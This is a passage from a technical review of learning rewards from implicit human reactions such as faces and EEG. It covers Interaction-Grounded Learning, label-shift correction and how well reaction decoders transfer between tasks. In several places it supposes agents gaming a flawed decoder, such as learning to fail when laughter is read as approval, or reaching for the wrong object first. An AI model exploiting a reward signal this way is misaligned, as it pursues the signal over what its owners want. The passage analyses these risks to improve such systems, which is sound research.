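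EMPATHIC builds the assumption into its decoder by withholding the state and the action, which is why Cui and colleagues could use the decoder on another task. Because the decoder receives only the face, it has to interpret the same frown the same way in every task. But people may still frown for different reasons in different tasks.

The Robotaxi recordings can't show whether people react to the reward or to the object that comes with it. Each kind of object in that game always has the same reward, so an observer who likes the look of the passengers produces the same data as one who likes the $6. An experiment could separate the two by changing each object's reward between episodes. If observers' facial reactions still depend on which object the bus hit when the reward is the same, the assumption is false.

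### Why a weak decoder can still rank policies

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) develops a theory of learning from feedback whose meaning the agent doesn't know. In each round, the agent observes a situation, takes one action and receives some feedback, such as a gesture or an EEG recording. The reward is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, and the agent never sees it. The theory assumes conditional independence within a single task, meaning that, given the reward, the feedback doesn't depend on the situation or the action.

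Suppose a decoder ψ turns each reaction into a number between 0 and 1. Let m₁ be its mean output after good outcomes and m₀ its mean output after bad ones. If a policy π produces a good outcome with probability V(π), its mean decoded score is

D(π) = V(π)m₁ + (1 − V(π))m₀ = m₀ + V(π)(m₁ − m₀)

The same equation holds for a baseline policy that the designer knows to be bad. Subtracting one from the other gives

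D(π) − D(bad) = (V(π) − V(bad)) × (m₁ − m₀)

The decoded gap between the policies is therefore the true gap multiplied by the decoder's slope, m₁ − m₀. This step relies on independence, which gives both policies the same m₁ and m₀. If people reacted to what the agent did as well as to the outcome, each policy would have its own pair of means.

Suppose the policy succeeds 80% of the time and the baseline 20%. A poor decoder outputs 0.55 on average after good outcomes and 0.45 after bad ones, so its slope is 0.1. The policy's average decoded score is then 0.53 and the baseline's is 0.47. The gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.06, but the better policy still scores higher. If people laugh at failures and the decoder counts laughter as approval, it might instead average 0.45 after good outcomes and 0.55 after bad ones. The slope is then −0.1, the baseline scores higher than the policy, and an agent trained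 on these scores learns to fail.

An inaccurate decoder can therefore still be used to compare policies, as long as its slope is positive and the same everywhere. A shallower slope means the agent needs more feedback. If the decoder in this example outputs only 0 or 1, the agent needs about 550 reactions to each policy before the gap of 0.06 is twice its standard error. A decoder that is right with probability a about both good and bad outcomes has a slope of 2a − 1, so the earlier rule that the necessary feedback grows with 1 / (2a − 1)² means that it grows with the inverse square of the slope.

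When there are more than two rewards, a decoder can score a worse policy above a better one. Suppose its output averages 0.6 after a passenger and 0.4 after either a roadblock or a parked car, since people's faces look nearly the same after both losses. One bus picks up passengers 60% of the time and otherwise hits parked cars, earning an average of 1.6 per event. Another picks up passengers half the time and otherwise hits roadblocks, earning an average of 2.5. Their decoded scores are 0.52 and 0.50, so the worse bus scores higher. To guarantee the right order with several rewards, the decoder's mean output has to rise in proportion to the reward.

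### Learning a decoder without a known reward

Xie and colleagues use the same equation to learn a decoder from scratch. The agent first acts at random and records the feedback. It then searches for the policy and decoder that together maximise the gap in decoded reward between the policy and random behaviour. A decoder that always outputs 1 produces no gap, because it gives both a score of 1. To produce a large gap, the decoder has to pick out feedback that a better policy would receive more often.

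They tested this with a game in which the agent looks at a handwritten digit and names it. The agent is then shown a handwritten 1 if its answer was correct and a 0 if it was wrong, but it isn't told which of these means "correct". After 60,000 random guesses, it learned to name 82% of new digits correctly. An agent given the true reward for each guess reached 86%, and one given the right answers reached 91%.

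Xie and colleagues show that sorting feedback into groups by appearance can fail to reveal which feedback means "correct", even with unlimited data. In their counterexample, a correct answer brings an image of one particular digit, say a 4, and a wrong answer brings any of the other nine. Random guesses are right a tenth of the time, so all ten digits appear equally often, whichever of them means "correct". The agent can identify that digit only by checking which feedback follows which actions in which situations.

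The search has two possible solutions, the best policy with the right decoder and the worst policy with a reversed one. The decoded gap is the policy's decoded reward minus that of random guessing. With ten possible answers, random guessing scores 0.1. A perfect policy with a perfect decoder has a gap of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. An always-wrong policy with a reversed decoder has a gap of (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1, so the search selects the correct solution. With two possible answers, random guessing scores 0.5 and both gaps are 0.5, so the data can't distinguish the two solutions.

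This is why random behaviour must be mostly bad. The formal condition is

(V(best) − V(bad)) × slope > V(bad)

If the best policy succeeds 80% of the time and the random one 20%, the slope must exceed one third, and the weak decoder above falls short of that. The condition is cautious because it guards against a reversed decoder with a slope of −1. If the feedback is so vague that no decoder has a slope above 0.1, then none has a slope below −0.1 either, since reversing a decoder's output only changes the sign of its slope. The condition then requires only that the random policy's success rate be closer to the worst policy's than to the best policy's.

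The theory works best when random behaviour usually fails but sometimes succeeds. In most robot tasks, it almost never succeeds. An arm that moves at random will almost never put a can in a bin, so the owner will almost never react to a success, and the agent will have almost nothing to contrast with the failures.

### Reactions to the object instead of the outcome

People also react to the objects they see. Someone may smile at a toy and grimace at a dirty tin, whatever the robot does with them. The can-sorting recordings are little help in measuring this because nearly every arm movement involved a different object.

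*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) studied the problem with simulated brain recordings. A simulated person imagines a 7, 8 or 9, and a program guesses the digit from the person's brain activity and displays its guess. The feedback mixes the person's response to seeing the displayed digit with their response to judging whether it matches. The original method's accuracy stayed at chance, about 33%.

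The equation for the decoded gap suggests why. Suppose the program always displays a 7, which is right a third of the time, and its decoder counts the brain's response to seeing a 7 as approval. The decoded score is 1 for this policy and 1/3 for random guessing, a gap of 2/3. Perfect guesses with a perfect decoder produce the same gap, so the gap doesn't favor them over always displaying a 7.

The 2022 method allows the reaction to depend on the action and learns a separate decoder for each action. In rounds where the program displayed a 7, for example, the sight of the 7 is always the same, so it can't explain differences in the reaction. The method trains one model to predict the reward from the situation and another to decode it from the reaction, and trains both to agree more on real pairs of situations and reactions than on shuffled ones. For a given action, the situation and the reaction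 have only the reward in common, so the models must learn the reward to do this. The program then chooses the sign of each decoder by assuming that the action is usually wrong when used at random. Accuracy was 89% with 1% noise in the feedback, 77% with 5% and 64% with 10%.

These signals came from a simulator that drew on real recordings. In a broader test on 271 classification datasets, the feedback consisted of the action and the reward. The new method averaged 36% accuracy and the original method 16%. Always giving the same answer scored 25%, and an agent that saw the reward scored 58%. On the 83 largest datasets, the new method reached 50%. The original method therefore does worse than always giving the same answer when its assumption fails badly, and the new one needs a lot of data.

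Using a separate decoder for each action also prevents the transfer between tasks that EMPATHIC needs. A decoder for "displayed a 7" is useless for a robot holding a can. The method corrects for the assumption's failures within one task by learning that task's peculiarities, so it has to learn new decoders for the next task.

Another remedy is to clean the signal first. Xie and colleagues note that brain researchers routinely estimate the part of a recording that the experimental conditions explain, subtract it and analyse the rest. This works if the same action sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. In Robotaxi, the object completely determines the reward, so subtracting the response to the object would also remove the response to the reward.

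A decoder that receives the situation and the action could in principle make these corrections itself. Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, tried this in the digit game. Their method looks for a decoder that minimises

I(Y; X, A | R) − β · I(X, A; R)

where Y is the feedback, X the situation, A the action and R the decoded reward. I measures how much information one thing carries about another. The first term is zero exactly when the feedback reveals nothing more about the situation or the action once the reward is given. The second, weighted by β, discourages decoders that ignore what the agent did.

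With clean feedback, agents whose decoders received only the feedback reached 82% accuracy, compared with 63% when the decoders also received the situation and the action. When a tenth of the feedback depended partly on the action, the figures were 74% and 50%. Results varied widely between runs, but withholding the situation and action helped in every condition tested. This supports Cui and colleagues' choice, at least where the assumption is roughly true.

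### Reactions that depend on the person

Recommender systems face a similar problem, since a "haha" reaction can mean praise from one reader and scorn from another. In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) let people differ in how they show satisfaction, but assume that each person shows it in the same way whatever action the system takes.

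Maghakian and colleagues' method tries to guess from the reaction which action the agent took. Suppose the agent shows one of ten articles at random, and readers are indifferent to most of them. A shrug is weak evidence of which article was shown. If a reaction raises the probability of one article from 10% to 40%, that article must have provoked an unusual reaction. They prove that if more than half of outcomes are neutral and the reward can be determined exactly from the reaction, a neutral outcome can at most double an action's probability. Any larger increase means that the reader was pleased or displeased.

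In a simulation with 100 users and 100 words, half the users gave every word the opposite meaning, and the method separated the two groups of users and the two groups of words. People who laugh at failures reverse the usual meaning of a reaction in the same way, which is harmless as long as the program can identify the person laughing.

On a real image-recommendation service, a version with only two outcomes, satisfied and not satisfied, increased dislikes by about 34% compared with the existing system. Strong dislike was as rare as strong approval, so the program misclassified one as the other. A version that added a third outcome for indifference and a rule marking some signals as definitely negative did not clearly increase dislikes.

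*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gave the first guarantee for reactions that depend on the person or situation. The guarantee assumes that, with K actions, the success rates in any situation add up to at most some α below K/2, and that the best action succeeds more often than α / (K − α). For example, if the success rates of ten actions add up to 2, the best one must succeed more than 25% of the time. Under these conditions, the total loss compared with the best policy grows in proportion to T^(2/3) over T rounds, so the average loss per round halves when the number of rounds increases eightfold.

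All these versions cover a single action followed by a reaction. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to tasks with several steps and one reaction at the end. The reaction may depend on the person and on the final state, but not on how the agent got there. Some final states are equally good or bad whatever the agent does next, such as a conversation in which a chatbot can only answer "I don't know". The value of such a state can't be learned from reactions, so the designer has to supply it.

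The later versions gain this freedom by assuming instead that some decoder can recover the reward perfectly from the reaction and whatever else the reaction may depend on. The 2021 version needs only a sufficient slope. Perfect decoding is plausible for a "dislike" button but far from true of faces. Independence can also be relaxed only so far, because, as Maghakian and colleagues note, the problem becomes intractable if reactions may depend arbitrarily on both the person and the action.

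### Pre-training compared with learning from scratch

Pre-training on a known task and Interaction-Grounded Learning both rely on independence. A pre-trained decoder needs reactions to keep their meaning from one task to another, while Interaction-Grounded Learning, which learns a decoder from scratch, needs this only within the task at hand. That is a much weaker requirement, and a decoder learned this way can also learn its owner's habits without a calibration game.

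In return, it needs a lot of random behaviour, most of it bad. If each of the 60,000 guesses in the digit game had needed ten seconds of a person's attention, the person would have watched for about 167 hours. A pre-trained decoder is ready on the first day, and the labels from its training task show which reactions are good, so the new robot doesn't have to behave badly. However, the decoder must be trained on a task in which people want what the reward measures.

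The two approaches could be combined. A pre-trained decoder with a small positive slope could identify which of the two solutions is correct and which is inverted, even in a task where random behaviour succeeds half the time. The robot could then refine the decoder on its owner's reactions. The pre-trained decoder would only need to get the direction right in the new task, and the direction is more likely to carry over than an exact probability.

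### Crashes that amuse and tasks that bore

Suppose a sorting robot knocks over a tower of cans and its owner laughs. The laugh reflects the owner's reward if they would gladly see it happen again, and the decoder is then right about the owner even if the designer disapproves. But if the owner laughs and still wants the cans in the bin, the laugh depends on how the failure looked, and the independence assumption doesn't hold.

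A person who laughs at an occasional spectacular crash does more damage than one who laughs at every failure. Laughter at every failure reverses the slope, which a designer who notices can correct by changing the sign, but laughter at an occasional crash leaves the slope positive for ordinary behaviour. Suppose the decoder outputs 0.7 on average after successes, 0.3 after quiet failures and 0.8 after spectacular ones. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise fails quietly scores 0.62, while one that succeeds 20% of the time and otherwise fails spectacularly scores 0.78. An agent that maximises the decoded score will find the second policy if it can, although such crashes may have been too rare in the training data to affect the decoder's measured accuracy.

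Boredom does less harm if it affects everything equally. Suppose the means are 0.7 and 0.3 in a lively game but 0.45 and 0.40 in a slow sorting task. The slope falls from 0.4 to 0.05, so the robot needs about 64 times as much feedback, but it will still rank policies correctly. It would go wrong only if it compared scores between tasks or treated scores below 0.5 as disapproval, because a bored face would then count against everything the robot did. A third class for indifference, as in the recommender system, would help.

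Boredom can reverse the ranking of policies if some are duller to watch than others. Suppose a careful robot succeeds 80% of the time and draws the bored reactions just described, for a score of 0.44. A reckless robot succeeds only 20% of the time, but people watch it closely, and the mean scores are 0.65 after successes and 0.45 after failures. Its overall score is 0.49, so it ranks above the careful robot, even though people prefer success to failure with both. A positive slope for each policy therefore doesn't guarantee the correct ranking when the policies have different starting points.

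Research on websites, where the implicit feedback is clicks and reading times rather than facial expressions, suggests that effects like these are common. Maghakian and colleagues cite one study in which readers clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time, and another in which time spent on a page depended on its topic, length and readability as well as on satisfaction.

### Changed frequencies and changed meanings

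Even if every reaction keeps its meaning in a new task, a decoder's probabilities can be wrong because good outcomes are rarer there. Suppose half of the outcomes in the training task were good, and the decoder gives a certain smile a 60% probability of following a good one. The odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so the smile is 1.5 times as likely after a good outcome as after a bad one. In a new task where only a tenth of outcomes are good, the odds before anyone smiles are 1 to 9. The smile raises them to 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 14%.

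For any number of classes, the correction is

P_new(r | x) ∝ P_old(r | x) × q(r) / p(r)

where p(r) is how often reward r occurred in the training data and q(r) is how often it occurs in the new task. The results then need rescaling so that they add up to 1. Dividing by p(r) is the step that keeps the belief update in Robotaxi from favouring common rewards.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call this kind of change label shift. Their example is pneumonia. During an outbreak more patients have the disease, but it causes the same symptoms as before, so a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia. Reactions are like symptoms because the outcome causes them. The correction is valid if P(x | r) is the same in both tasks (the independence assumption), the decoder's original probabilities were accurate, and every outcome in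 the new task also occurred in training. The last condition fails for a robot that can drop a can on its owner's foot, because that outcome has no counterpart in Robotaxi.

The designer needs to know q as well, and in a task with unknown rewards nobody has counted the good outcomes. Lipton and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled data. Suppose the decoder calls 70% of good outcomes and 30% of bad ones "good" in the training task, and calls 34% of all outcomes "good" in the new one. Then

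0.34 = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), so q = (0.34 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.1

*Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) gives the same calculation for more classes as q = C⁻¹q̃. The confusion matrix C lists how often the decoder gives each answer for each true class, and q̃ lists how often it gives each answer in the new task.

The denominator, 0.7 − 0.3, is the decoder's slope. If the slope is zero, the calculation is impossible, and if it is small, chance variation in the share of "good" answers changes the estimate a lot. In this example, 100 reactions would give an estimate of 0.1 with a standard error of about 0.12, which is too large to be useful, and 1,000 would reduce the error to about 0.04. The robot also has to repeat the estimate as it learns, because its improvement changes q. Once half of its actions succeed, a smile again indicates a 60% chance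 that the action succeeded.

A robot can skip the correction if it only compares policies, because a change in frequency doesn't affect the slope. It needs the correction if it acts on single reactions, for example by stopping whenever failure seems likely.

Reweighting can't correct for a change in what reactions mean, and unlabelled reactions often can't reveal one. If the share of reactions the decoder calls "good" falls from 50% to 34%, good outcomes may have become rarer. It is also possible that half the outcomes are still good but the owner smiles less, so the decoder calls 50% of good outcomes and 18% of bad ones "good", which also averages 34%. Apart from chance variation, a share below 30% or above 70% can't result from the decoder's original error rates at any frequency of good outcomes, so the reactions themselves must have changed.

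Otherwise somebody has to label a few outcomes in the new task. A decoder that is still right 70% of the time will agree with more than half of 20 labels about 95% of the time, so 20 key presses from the owner would usually show if the reactions' meaning had reversed. Detecting a drop in the slope from 0.4 to 0.2 would take about a hundred labels.

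## How far decoders have carried over to new tasks

If reactions depend only on reward, a decoder trained on one task should work on any other. Few researchers have tested this directly, and much of what they call generalisation involves a smaller change, such as a new recording of the same person. The tests fall into five grades, according to how much changes between training and use:

1. New episodes, with the same person and task. Examples are the held-out Robotaxi episodes of Cui and colleagues and *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions*.
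2. New people, with the same task. Examples are the live Robotaxi sessions and the neck-worn camera of Parreira and colleagues.
3. A new but similar task. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, moved decoders between simple computer games.
4. A task with a different length or structure. Cui and colleagues' can-sorting robot belongs here. So does the work of Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, who took a decoder from an assembly task to a packing task.
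5. Life outside the laboratory. *Signal or 'Noise'* describes how people reacted to a coffee robot in a university hallway, although the researchers did not run a decoder there.

Sorting cans with a robot was a new task for the decoder, but the test was made easier by the fact that the decoder had already learned from the people who watched the robot.

### New people, same videos

Parreira and colleagues showed 25 people the same 30 short videos. Ten showed a robot failing, ten a person failing, and ten no failure. Two infrared cameras on a neckband filmed each viewer's chin and cheeks from below, and a network reconstructed the whole face from these images. A decoder then had to distinguish the moments after a failure from the videos without one.

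The decoder was right 65.8% of the time for people it had not learned from, compared with about 58% for always answering "no failure". Decoders trained on 5% of one person's data and tested on the rest were right 84.7% of the time.

This large gap fits other evidence that personal data helps, but the way the researchers split the data probably widens it. They chose the 5% at random from recordings with 12 frames per second, so most test frames came within a second or so of a training frame. This can inflate scores in the same way as overlapping fNIRS windows. Everyone also watched the same videos, so even the lower figure does not show how the decoder would handle a failure absent from its training data.

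### From one computer game to another

Xu and colleagues recorded EEG from five people who watched a program play three games on a grid. In Wobble, a cursor moves left or right towards a target at most three squares away. In Catch, a cart moves sideways to catch a falling egg. In Maze, the program has to find its way to a fixed target. The program made a move every 1.5 seconds in each game, and some moves were wrong.

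The researchers trained decoders to detect error-related potentials in one game and applied them to another without retraining. The scores below are AUCs, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Game tested | Trained on the same game | Trained on another game |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.89 | 0.81 (Catch), 0.69 (Wobble) |
| Catch | 0.83 | 0.79 (Maze) |
| Wobble | 0.77 | 0.68 (Maze) |

This is good evidence that an EEG decoder can move to a similar task without labels from that task. In Catch, the best move is obvious, so a program can label every move. A person could therefore calibrate a decoder on Catch and use it in Maze, where nobody has worked out the best moves.

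The loss of accuracy still means that an agent needs more feedback. If the decoder's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread for errors and correct moves, an AUC of 0.89 corresponds to an accuracy of about 81%, 0.81 to about 73%, and 0.69 to about 64%. Under the rule that the necessary feedback grows with 1 / (2a − 1)², where a is accuracy, a Maze agent would need a little under twice as much feedback from the Catch decoder as from one trained on Maze, and about five times as much from the Wobble decoder. Wobble also had the lowest score when the researchers trained and tested on the same game, so people may respond more weakly to it.

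In all three games, each move was a separate event with a clear beginning, the pace was the same, and the average brain responses peaked at similar times. A household task might not share these features. If the timing differs more between tasks, a decoder may need the latency correction that EEG researchers have developed, which requires some labels from the new task.

Detection also depended on the kind of error. In Maze, the decoder detected 77% of the errors in which the program moved to a wrong square, but 72% of those in which it stayed where it was. People may respond more to visible movement than to stillness, in which case a decoder might do worse in a task where most errors are failures to act. But they may also be responding to how bad the error is, since a wrong move usually wastes two steps, one to make it and one to undo it, while staying still wastes only one.

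Xu and colleagues also used EEG feedback to train a Maze agent. People watched 20 complete games before training began, and the agent learned an extra reward function from their responses. This took an average of about 506 responses per person, compared with 2,070 when people responded to every move the agent made while learning. At 1.5 seconds per move, that is about 13 minutes of watching instead of 52. The feedback made learning about 2.25 times as fast. However, Xu and colleagues do not state whether the decoder came from Catch or from Maze itself, so the speed-up is not clear evidence that a transferred decoder is good enough to train an agent.

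### From spelling to watching a cursor

*A deep neural network and transfer learning combined method for cross-task classification* (2024) covers a larger change of task. The source recordings came from people spelling words with keyboards they controlled by gaze or brain activity, who sometimes saw the program select a wrong letter. In the new task, six other people watched a cursor move towards or away from a target.

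The researchers pre-trained a network on one of the spelling tasks, continued its training on one of the six people who had watched the cursor, and tested it on the other five. They repeated this for each person. Average accuracy was 78.45% after pre-training on the brain-controlled keyboard and 77.54% after pre-training on the gaze-controlled one, compared with 75.84% without pre-training. However, for the network that continued its training on the sixth person, pre-training on the gaze recordings lowered accuracy from 70.80% to 66.53%.

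Each of these networks was trained with labels from the new task, covering more than 1,000 events from one person. The experiment therefore tests whether old recordings improve a decoder that already has new ones, not whether a decoder works without new recordings.

The improvement is also hard to interpret because the cursor moved in the right direction about 79% of the time. Always answering "correct" would have been slightly more accurate than the average network, whether or not it was pre-trained. A network can become more accurate on such data just by flagging fewer errors, which would make it less useful to a robot.

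Evidence from other brain recordings is weaker still. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of its fNIRS decoders transferred poorly between tasks. The EEG-guided robot arms of Kim and colleagues do not test transfer, because nobody watched the arms. In the second experiment, the program fed the recordings to the decoder in sequence, which suggests that the recordings were not chosen to fit the arm's movements.

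### From the taxi game to a sorting robot

Cui and colleagues took their decoder from a computer game, Robotaxi, to a real robot arm. Fourteen of the 17 people who had watched Robotaxi also watched the arm, which stood at a table with cans, a bottle and several boxes. Their pay in dollars matched the arm's rewards.

The arm replayed eight movements, or trajectories, that the researchers had taught it by guiding it by hand, and it did not learn during the experiment. Each trajectory lasted less than 20 seconds, and each observer saw seven of the eight. A trajectory had a return of +2 for a can, −1 for any other object, or 0 if the bin stayed empty.

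Cui and colleagues had to drop the decoder's classification into +6, −1 and −5, because these rewards do not exist in the sorting task. The new decoder, also trained on the Robotaxi recordings, only estimated whether an event was good or bad. They call this estimate a positivity score.

They also averaged the scores of all the pooled frames in each trajectory, because the Robotaxi window was too short to cover a whole action. In effect, they treated each trajectory as one long action about which the observer has a single opinion. They then averaged the results across observers.

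| Rank | Target of the movement | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Red bottle first, followed by a can | 0.163 |
| 2nd | Waterloo can | 0.156 |
| 3rd | White can | 0.138 |
| 4th | Red bottle only | 0.107 |
| 5th | Brown box | 0.097 |
| 6th | Yellow can | 0.087 |
| 7th | Green box | 0.073 |
| 8th | White box | 0.045 |

The ranking agreed well with the true returns (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). The size of τ also reveals how many mistakes the ranking contains. For eight trajectories with three possible returns, and with the usual correction for ties, τ rounds to 0.70 only if 21 of the 28 pairs had different returns and the scores put 19 of those in the right order:

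τ = (19 − 2) / √(21 × 28) ≈ 0.70

If only cans could earn +2, these numbers also imply that the arm never put the yellow can in the bin. In that case, at least one of the two mistakes was to rank this harmless failure below a trajectory in which the arm binned a wrong object, either the red bottle or the brown box. The decoder had learned only from moments when the bus reached an object, so its trouble with a trajectory in which nothing was gained or lost is unsurprising.

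Only the order of the scores is useful, since a cut-off of 0.5 would count even the highest score as disapproval. Parts of that order could easily change with other observers, because several neighbouring scores differ by 0.01 or less.

In the trajectory with the highest score, the robot first reached for the wrong object and ended with a can. Its lead is too small to mean much, but an observer's relief could produce a higher score. An observer who expected to lose a dollar and then gained two has a larger prediction error than one who expected the can from the start. A robot that maximised such scores might therefore learn to reach for the wrong object first.

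The significance test applies to the average over all observers, which includes about 12 viewings of each trajectory. Cui and colleagues also ranked the trajectories for each observer separately, but each ranking has only seven items. A random ranking of seven items often has a τ above 0.3 or below −0.3, so one observer's result is weak evidence either way. If a robot has a single owner, that person would have to watch each movement many times to provide a comparable average and might stop reacting long before then.

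The result shows that a decoder trained on the faces of people watching a driving game remained useful with a slow, physical robot. The transfer was still modest, because the decoder had been trained on the same observers, who had money at stake and little else to look at. It also only ranked finished movements, so the experiment does not show that a robot can learn a new task from the decoder's scores.

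### A live detector in an unfamiliar task

Stiber and colleagues changed both the people and the task between training and testing. They trained a detector on the facial action units of people reacting to a robot's errors during an assembly task. Fourteen new people then worked with a robot arm that used this detector, first to build a bench and then to pack objects into boxes. Another fourteen had to report the robot's errors themselves.

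The detector works in several steps:

1. It classifies each moment of the video as a possible reaction to an error or not.
2. It raises a flag if more than half of the last four seconds look like such a reaction.
3. It ignores the flag unless the robot has moved within the last three seconds.
4. The robot pauses and asks a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?"
5. If the person answers that nothing is wrong, the detector temporarily becomes less sensitive.

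The system also used a language model to recognise spoken reactions and explicit reports. The researchers adapted the model's instructions to each task but did not train the face detector on packing. The table shows what first alerted the robot to its errors.

| Source of detection | Assembly | Packing |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 23% | 46% |
| Spoken reaction | 15% | 8% |
| Explicit report | 62% | 46% |

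The system detected every error that people noticed in either task, but the face detector accounted for less than half of the detections. The shares are imprecise because each person encountered only two planned errors per task.

Even so, the detector found a larger share of the errors in the unfamiliar task. Stiber and colleagues point out that people were busy building during assembly and did not always look at the robot, whereas during packing they had little to do but watch. People's attention may therefore matter more than a familiar task. Task order may also have contributed, since everyone packed second, after seeing a robot make mistakes.

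In a packing task, the robot with the detector detected errors after 4.78 seconds on average, compared with 6.74 seconds for the other robot. Reading faces and spoken reactions does not explain this advantage, because detecting errors that way took 5.44 seconds, while explicit reports to the same robot took 4.04 seconds, although this difference was not significant. People reported errors sooner to this robot than to the other, perhaps because being asked questions made them more willing to speak up.

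Stiber and colleagues do not report how often the robot asked when nothing was wrong. This number matters for a moderately accurate decoder. With the earlier example of a robot that errs in 5% of its actions, a decoder that is right 70% of the time would prompt about eight unnecessary questions for every error it caught. Some participants liked being asked, but the feedback is then explicit, and the decoder only decides when to request it.

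### A coffee robot in a hallway

The field study in *Signal or 'Noise'* shows what a decoder would face outside the laboratory. For about three weeks, a robot arm made coffee for anyone who ordered it on a touch screen. Some of its failures were planned, such as not putting a cup under the machine, and others were accidental. The researchers recorded 39 interactions with 49 people, 13 of them in groups, and coded the videos by hand.

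The same reactions often accompanied both good and bad behaviour by the robot.

| Reaction | Share of errors | Share of interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |

The two columns cover very different lengths of time. The first reaction to an error lasted about nine seconds on average, while a whole interaction lasted more than five minutes. If people smiled about as often during the first reactions as during whole interactions, their smiles were probably concentrated around the errors. A decoder that treated smiling as approval could then reward the robot for its failures.

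Grimaces and shocked expressions are better signs of an error, but each appeared after fewer than a quarter of errors. Physical help is common and specific, but a decoder that uses only facial expressions would miss it. Help also made some labels wrong, because when people tried to assist and did the wrong thing, the robot could not recognise what had happened, and they blamed the robot for the resulting failure.

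### Events of a different length

The timing a decoder learns in a fast game may be useless with a slow robot. In Robotaxi, the decoder used at most about 3.6 seconds of video after an event. With the coffee robot, people first reacted an average of 18.81 seconds after the error became visible. The standard deviation was 36.56 seconds, so a few very late reactions probably raised this average. Still, a decoder with the Robotaxi window would miss those late reactions.

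One error can also have a chain of consequences. In one interaction, the robot dropped a coffee capsule, made the motions of inserting it anyway, and brewed a cup of hot water. A decoder has to connect a customer's disappointment at the hot water with the dropped capsule. Of the 22 errors that the robot did not correct at once, about 64% drew further reactions later.

Averaging over a whole trajectory avoids the problem of timing, and it worked in the sorting experiment of Cui and colleagues, although they did not compare it with other methods. But the average depends on the trajectory's length. If a smile raises the score from 0.1 to 0.5 for three seconds, the average is 0.18 over a 15-second trajectory and 0.16 over a 20-second one. This difference is larger than most of the gaps between neighbours in the robot's ranking. Averaging also hides which part of a long action people liked.

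The four-second rule of Stiber and colleagues worked as part of a live system, but it flags an expression only if it lasts more than two seconds, so it misses a brief wince. Cui and colleagues suggest training and testing on tasks with a wider range of timings, which would show whether one decoder can handle both fast and slow events.

### Attention elsewhere and boredom

A person who isn't watching the robot can't react to what it does. In the hallway, people used their phones in 38% of interactions and looked away in 56%, not counting what they did during errors. Their faces still moved, because messages and passers-by also made them smile.

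Stiber and colleagues ignore reactions while the robot is idle, which removes some of these false signals. They tested this rule only as part of the whole system. It would help less with a coffee robot that moves for minutes at a time, since people would often smile at their phones while the arm was moving. *Signal or 'Noise'* proposes using gaze and an analysis of the scene to work out what a person is reacting to. The researchers have not yet tested this in the hallway.

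Boredom is harder to correct for because bored people stop reacting, rather than reacting in misleading ways. Seven people returned to the coffee robot at least once. Five of them stopped filming it, and three became disengaged, for example by walking away while it worked. The sample is small, but people would have far more time to get bored with a robot in their home.

The researchers suggest that small talk could keep people interested. They built a conversational component for the coffee robot but left it switched off, so the idea remains untested. Cui and colleagues instead paid their observers in both the taxi game and the sorting task, so their result does not show whether a decoder trained on people with a financial stake would work on people without one.

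### Changed expectations

Three of the seven returning customers reacted when the coffee robot got something right that it had previously got wrong. One said "it worked this time", and another leaned in, smiled and gave a thumbs up. People who had never seen the robot fail would have had less reason to react to the same action.

Such reactions are a particular problem for error detectors, which often learn to separate errors from ordinary behaviour. In Parreira and colleagues' neck-camera experiment, the videos without a failure served as neutral examples. A decoder trained on this contrast could learn to detect any remarkable event instead of errors specifically, and might then flag a robot's first success after a series of failures as another error. Adding surprising successes to the training videos would be a simple way to test this.

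Cui and colleagues propose modelling the observer's expectations explicitly, but have not tried it. Stiber and colleagues suggest that a robot could keep training its detector on people's answers to its questions. So far, their system uses the answers only to adjust its sensitivity. Each person also used the system for only one session, which is too short to show whether it can keep up as their expectations change.

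### Reactions to other people

Groups spoke 68.6 sentences per interaction, compared with 3.07 for customers who came alone. Much of the groups' talk had nothing to do with the robot. They spoke 4.18 irrelevant sentences per minute, compared with 0.10 for customers who came alone. People in groups also react to one another, so one person's laugh can spread to everyone present.

A robot that counts copied reactions as separate evidence will become too confident. Suppose a frown is four times as likely after a bad event as after a good one, and the robot starts with even odds. One frown raises the probability of a bad event to 80%. If four friends then copy the frown, the robot has no new evidence about the event, but if it treats all five frowns as independent, it will calculate odds of 1,024 to 1, or a probability of 99.9%.

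*Signal or 'Noise'* suggests giving more weight to reactions that several members of a group share, or building separate models for groups. The field study tested neither idea. Extra weight for shared reactions would help if people respond to the robot independently, but it would hurt if they are copying each other or laughing at the same joke. To tell these cases apart, the decoder would need data on who reacted first and where everyone was looking.

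In groups, speech may be a better source of information than faces. Group members volunteered details about 95.65% of the errors, such as what had gone wrong or why, while people on their own did so for 15%. Stiber and colleagues' laboratory detector already used a language model to interpret speech. In a crowded hallway, it would also have to work out which remarks were about the robot. Even the researchers often needed the video to understand what people meant by "it".
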